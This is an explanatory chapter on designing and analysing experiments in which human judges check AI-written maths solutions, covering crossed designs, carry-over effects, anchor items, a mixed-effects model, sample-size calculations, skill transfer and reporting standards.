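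## How can a study separate the effect of the judges from the effect of the format?

A study can separate the two effects by testing every combination of format and judge set-up at the same time and randomly assigning who judges what. Researchers call this a crossed design. It shows whether one format is better, whether one set-up is better, and whether the set-up changes the gap between the formats. Detecting a change in the gap takes by far the most data. At about 75% accuracy, reliably detecting a five-point change takes at least 9,400 judgments, roughly ten times as many as Khan and colleagues collected in their main experiment.

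### One complete design

Suppose researchers want to know whether telling judges if their verdicts were right changes how much a criticism of each solution helps them. They collect 100 maths problems with solutions by one AI model, and half of the solutions are wrong. In format A, the judge sees the solution and another model's criticism of it, while in format B the judge sees only the solution. The researchers recruit 320 people who pass the same screening. Software randomly picks half of them to get feedback after every verdict, and the other half get none. Pay, instructions and time limits are the same for both groups.

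Each judge works through two blocks of 50 solutions, one in each format. The researchers split the problems into two sets, use four versions of the task, and assign equal numbers of judges from each group to each version.

| Version | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Format A, problem set 1 | Format B, problem set 2 |
| 2 | Format A, problem set 2 | Format B, problem set 1 |
| 3 | Format B, problem set 1 | Format A, problem set 2 |
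| 4 | Format B, problem set 2 | Format A, problem set 1 |

No judge sees the same problem twice, but each solution is shown in both formats, to different judges. Everyone then judges a final block of 40 solutions without feedback. Half of these are new solutions by the same model, and half are by a model whose work the judges haven't seen. The two kinds come in random order, with equal numbers in each format.

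Each part of the design removes a different explanation for the results.

| Part of the design | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random assignment after screening | The feedback group had better judges from the start |
| Both groups work in the same weeks | The available workers or the instructions changed over time |
| Every solution appears in both formats | One format had easier solutions |
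| Half of the judges start with each format | One format came later, when judges were more practised or more tired |
| Everyone knows that half the solutions are wrong | Feedback helped only by revealing this share |
| The final block includes a new model | The judges' improvement depended on the first model's habits |

None of the verification experiments covered so far combined all of these parts. In the month-long pilot by Kirchner and colleagues, for example, every judge saw the training rounds in the same order.

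Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021) warn in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* that researchers often post each condition as a separate task, which undermines random assignment because workers can choose the one they prefer. It's safer to post one task and randomly assign people to a condition after they accept it. Dropout can still bias the comparison. If weak judges quit after being told repeatedly that they are wrong, the feedback group will look better because the stronger judges remain. Researchers should count the people who leave each group and include the judgments they completed before leaving in the analysis.

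### Should each judge see both formats?

Showing each judge both formats makes the comparison more precise, because a generally strong or weak judge affects both scores. But practice on one format may carry over to the other. For example, a judge who has read 50 criticisms may learn where the model tends to go wrong, and then do better on solutions shown without criticism.

When each judge uses both formats, balancing the order removes carry-over effects from the comparison only if they are equal in both directions. For example, practice on format A might help a lot with format B, while practice on B hardly helps with A.

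| Judges with feedback (invented figures) | Format A | Format B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Second block, after the other format | 82% | 78% | 4 points |
| Both blocks together | 81% | 74% | 7 points |

Suppose that judges without feedback learn nothing they can carry over, so their gap is 10 points in both blocks. The researchers would find a gap of 10 points without feedback and 7 with it. This difference would come entirely from having shown people both formats, but the researchers might conclude that feedback makes the criticism less useful.

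Having each judge use both formats works well when sessions are short and judges get no feedback or training, since they have little to carry over from one format to the other. It also makes sense if people will use both formats in practice. Assigning each judge to one format is safer when judges are supposed to learn something, so a study of feedback should do this if the budget allows. Otherwise, the researchers can decide in advance to report the first block separately. That comparison has no carry-over, but it is much less precise.

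Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) point out in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that order and carry-over effects arise when people see both conditions, but not when items appear in both. An output stays the same after a judge has seen it, so researchers should use every output in both formats wherever they can, even if each judge sees only one format.

### Anchor items

Balanced order stops learning and fatigue from favouring one format, but it doesn't show how large these effects were. To measure them, researchers can reuse a small set of outputs, called anchor items, at several points in the study. Because the outputs stay the same, a change in accuracy on them must come from the judges.

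The simplest version shows each judge the same outputs again, but judges may remember them. A better version divides 30 extra solutions, the anchors, into three sets of ten. Each judge sees one set at the start, one between the blocks and one at the end, and the researchers rotate the sets so that each set appears equally often at each point. Judges should get no feedback on the anchors, because they might pass the answers on to others.

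Anchors would have been especially useful in the prover-verifier pilot. If accuracy on new sneaky solutions fell by 10 points over the month while accuracy on the anchors fell by 4, about 6 points would be due to the new solutions. This assumes that practice and tiredness change judges' accuracy equally on both kinds of solution, which may not hold if the newer errors need different checks.

In small studies, anchors give only a rough estimate. If ten judges each judged 20 anchors at the start of the month and 20 at the end, the margin of error on the change would be about 8 points either way. In the larger design above, with 160 judges in each group and ten anchors per judge each time, it would be about 3 points.

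Unchanged accuracy on the anchors also doesn't prove that the judges didn't change, because learning and fatigue may have cancelled out. Giving judges a few anchors before and after a day's rest would help separate the two, since fatigue should mostly disappear overnight and learning should mostly remain.

### The statistical model

The researchers can estimate all of these effects together. Let p be the chance that judge j is right about output i. The model describes the log-odds of a right judgment as a sum:

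log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁F + β₂S + β₃FS + β₄T + uⱼ + vᵢ

F is +½ for format A and −½ for format B. S is +½ with feedback and −½ without. T is the trial number, counted from the middle of the session. With this coding,

- β₁ is the average gap between the formats,
- β₂ is the average effect of feedback,
- β₃ is how much feedback changes the gap between the formats,
- β₄ is the change in accuracy per trial, with learning and fatigue combined,
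- uⱼ is the judge's general skill, and
- vᵢ is how easy the output is.

If the researchers coded the formats and set-ups as 0 and 1 instead, β₁ would be the gap in only one of the two groups, and readers could easily mistake it for the average.

The statistical model usually needs two additions. First, it should let the change per trial differ between the groups, because feedback needs time to work. Second, it should let the effect of the format vary between judges and between outputs, because some judges benefit more than others from format A, and a criticism makes some outputs easier to check but not others. Without the second addition, the estimates will look more certain than they are.

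Even when β₃ is zero, the gap in percentage points can change. If format A always adds 0.4 to the log-odds, it raises accuracy from 60% to about 69%, but from 85% to only about 89%, so the gap shrinks from about 9 points to 4. Researchers should therefore report the gap in both log-odds and percentage points, and say in advance which one they will use to answer the question.

### Why outputs count as a sample

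The terms uⱼ and vᵢ treat both the judges and the outputs as samples from larger groups. Most readers accept this for judges, because they want results that apply beyond the 320 people in the study. The same reason applies to the 100 solutions. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, show that ignoring either kind of variation can seriously bias the analysis, and that researchers seldom take the choice of stimuli into account. If format A's lead comes from five unusually helpful criticisms, it may disappear with another hundred problems, however many people judged the first hundred.

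The same reasoning applies to replications. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new items as well as new people, and often more items than the original study had. A replication that reuses the old outputs could get the same result only because of quirks in those outputs.

The NYU debate experiment accounted for judges but not for questions. In their main tests, Michael and colleagues treated sessions as independent, although they had used some questions more than once and taken several questions from the same story. They checked whether results varied much less within a question or story than across the whole dataset, and mostly found that they didn't. This is mildly reassuring, but human debates averaged only about 1.5 sessions per question, so the check could easily have missed moderate differences in difficulty.

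### How many judgments are enough?

A simple calculation gives the minimum. Suppose accuracy is about 75%, all judgments are independent, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided 5% test. To detect a five-point difference between two formats, each format needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,180 judgments

or about 2,350 in all. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% test and the 80% chance of detection, and 0.75 × 0.25 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong judgment.

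A change in the gap depends on four accuracies instead of two, which doubles the variance. Each of the four combinations of format and set-up therefore needs about 2,350 judgments, or about 9,400 in total. A study with 1,000 judgments could reliably detect only changes of about 15 points or more. Many experiments that report "no interaction" were probably too small to detect an interaction of realistic size.

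Real judgments aren't independent, because each judge and each output contributes many of them. When judges see both formats, as in the design above, the variance of the estimated change in the gap is roughly

0.75 / n + 2σ_J² / J + σ_I² / I

Here n is the number of judgments per combination, J is the number of judges in each set-up, and I is the number of outputs. σ_J is the standard deviation of the true gap between formats across judges, and σ_I is the standard deviation of the effect of feedback on that gap across outputs. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point change requires a total variance of at most (0.05 / 2.8)², or about 0.00032.

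Suppose both standard deviations are 10 points and each judge makes 100 judgments, half in each format.

| Assumption | Judges needed | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments independent | 94 | 9,400 |
| Judges differ, outputs don't | 220 | 22,000 |
| Both differ, 400 outputs | 240 | 24,000 |
| Both differ, 200 outputs | 260 | 26,000 |
| Both differ, 100 outputs | 320 | 32,000 |

The last row shows the design described above. At 45 seconds per judgment, it would take about 400 hours and cost $8,000 at $20 an hour, not counting the anchors and the final block. That is affordable for short maths solutions but probably too much for long debates between people. For those debates, researchers will usually have to settle for detecting larger changes, such as a ten-point change, which needs only a quarter of the independent judgments.

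With 31 outputs or fewer, no number of judges would be enough under these assumptions, because the last term alone would exceed the limit. Judd and colleagues show in their 2017 review that in many designs, adding people increases the chance of detecting an effect only up to a maximum, which may be well below 100% if there are few items. They cite a review of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items. A verification experiment with those numbers would have spent money on judges that it should have spent on more items.

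Spreading a fixed number of judgments over many outputs is also better than having every judge assess the same ones. Two hundred judges could each see a different selection from 400 solutions without doing any more work.

Giving each judge only one format avoids carry-over between formats, but it requires considerably more judges. If judges' true accuracy on a format has a standard deviation of 8 points, the number of judges in the second row of the table rises from 220 to about 420.

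The 10-point standard deviations are guesses. A pilot can provide estimates, but those from a small pilot will be imprecise, so the researchers should try several values before deciding how many people to recruit.

### Measuring whether skill transfers

The final block measures how well the judges' skill carries over to a new model. The transfer gap is

accuracy on the practised source − accuracy on a new source of matched difficulty

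Both accuracies should come from the final block. If researchers took the first from the practice blocks, they would be comparing judges who were still learning, and perhaps getting feedback, with the same judges later.

The hard part is matching the difficulty of the two models' solutions. If the new model makes subtler errors, judges will be less accurate on its solutions even if their skill carries over fully. Researchers can run a pilot and choose sets of solutions from the two models that untrained people judge equally accurately. But if the pilot has only a few judges, the match will be partly due to chance, and some difference in difficulty will probably remain.

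An untrained control group corrects for that difference. Its members are randomly assigned from the same pool and judge only the final block. In this invented example, the new model's solutions are harder for everyone to judge.

| Invented figures | Practised source | New source | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges trained with feedback | 85% | 74% | 11 points |
| Untrained control group | 75% | 68% | 7 points |
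| Gain from training | 10 points | 6 points | 4 points |

Of the 10-point gain from training, 6 points carried over to the new source and 4 were specific to the first model. Without the control group, the 11-point gap would suggest that the whole gain had vanished. If the control group had scored 74% on the new source, none of the gain would have carried over. If it had scored 80%, training would have made judges worse on that source, which could happen when a tell reverses.

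The judges who practised without feedback provide a second comparison. They have seen as many solutions as the feedback group, so the difference between the two groups shows what feedback added to practice.

The 4-point figure is a difference between two gaps, so measuring it takes as much data as detecting a change in the gap between formats. With 160 people in each group and 20 solutions per source, each of the four accuracies would rest on 3,200 judgments. That exceeds the minimum of 2,350 for a five-point effect, but 3,200 could still be too few because judges and solutions differ. The number of solutions matters especially because each solution comes from only one source, so it can't appear under both conditions. The researchers should draw each judge's 20 solutions from a much larger pool.

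A transfer gap can appear even if judges didn't learn tells. They may have learned that the first model often gets percentages wrong and started recalculating them, which is real checking but less useful on a model with other weaknesses. To test whether judges rely on a suspected tell, the researchers could edit it out of some solutions, leave the errors in, and see whether the judges' accuracy falls.

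It's also better to use several new models, with a few solutions from each, than to use only one. A cue can work on one model and fail on the next, as informality did for one of the experts on AI text.

### What a report should say about its judges

Published studies often leave out what readers need to know about the judges. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues) reviewed 284 computational linguistics conference papers in which people evaluated long generated texts, and found that details of the procedure were frequently missing. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 113 human baselines, which are human results that researchers compare with an AI model's, and found shortcomings.

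Several groups have published reporting rules that cover much of what the report of a verification experiment needs. Ramírez and colleagues examined reports of 171 crowdsourcing experiments and wrote a checklist for future ones. It covers how researchers assigned people to conditions, whether the conditions ran at the same time or one after another, and what pilots they ran. It also covers training, pay, time limits and the rules for rejecting work. Researchers who use test questions to catch careless workers should say how they chose the questions, how often the questions appeared and what score a worker needed. Researchers who report several experiments in one paper should complete the checklist separately for each.

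*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, adds that developers who use human baselines should report how many people took part, their qualifications, and how much time and what resources they had. Developers should also report how they recruited people and anything about recruitment that probably biased the sample. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asks authors for the full instructions, screenshots and details of pay. An adequate answer can be short. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) states that its judges were four practising chemists who did the work as part of their jobs for no extra pay.

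These rules were not written specifically for verification experiments, which need a few more details. A report should state at least the following.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Number of judges, where they came from, and what they knew about the subject | To decide which other people the result applies to |
| Screening rules, exclusions and dropouts in each group, with results before and after exclusions | To see how much selection changed the accuracy |
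| Training, feedback, hours worked and judgments per judge | To distinguish newcomers from practised judges |
| Base pay, the exact bonus rule, and what judges knew about it | To work out whether careful checking was worth their time |
| Time limits, permitted tools and measures against hidden AI use | To know what the judges could check, and with what help |
| Share of wrong outputs, where the errors came from, and whether judges knew the share | To interpret the accuracy and judge how hard the errors were to find |
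| False acceptance and false rejection rates for each format and set-up | To tell better checking from greater strictness |
| Number of different outputs, and how much results varied between judges and between outputs | To judge whether the result would hold with new ones |

The most useful addition is the data, with one row per judgment. Each row should give the judge's anonymous code, the output, the format, the set-up, the trial number, the correct answer, the verdict and the time taken. Other researchers could then fit the model above, check the order effects and apply different exclusion rules without rerunning the experiment.
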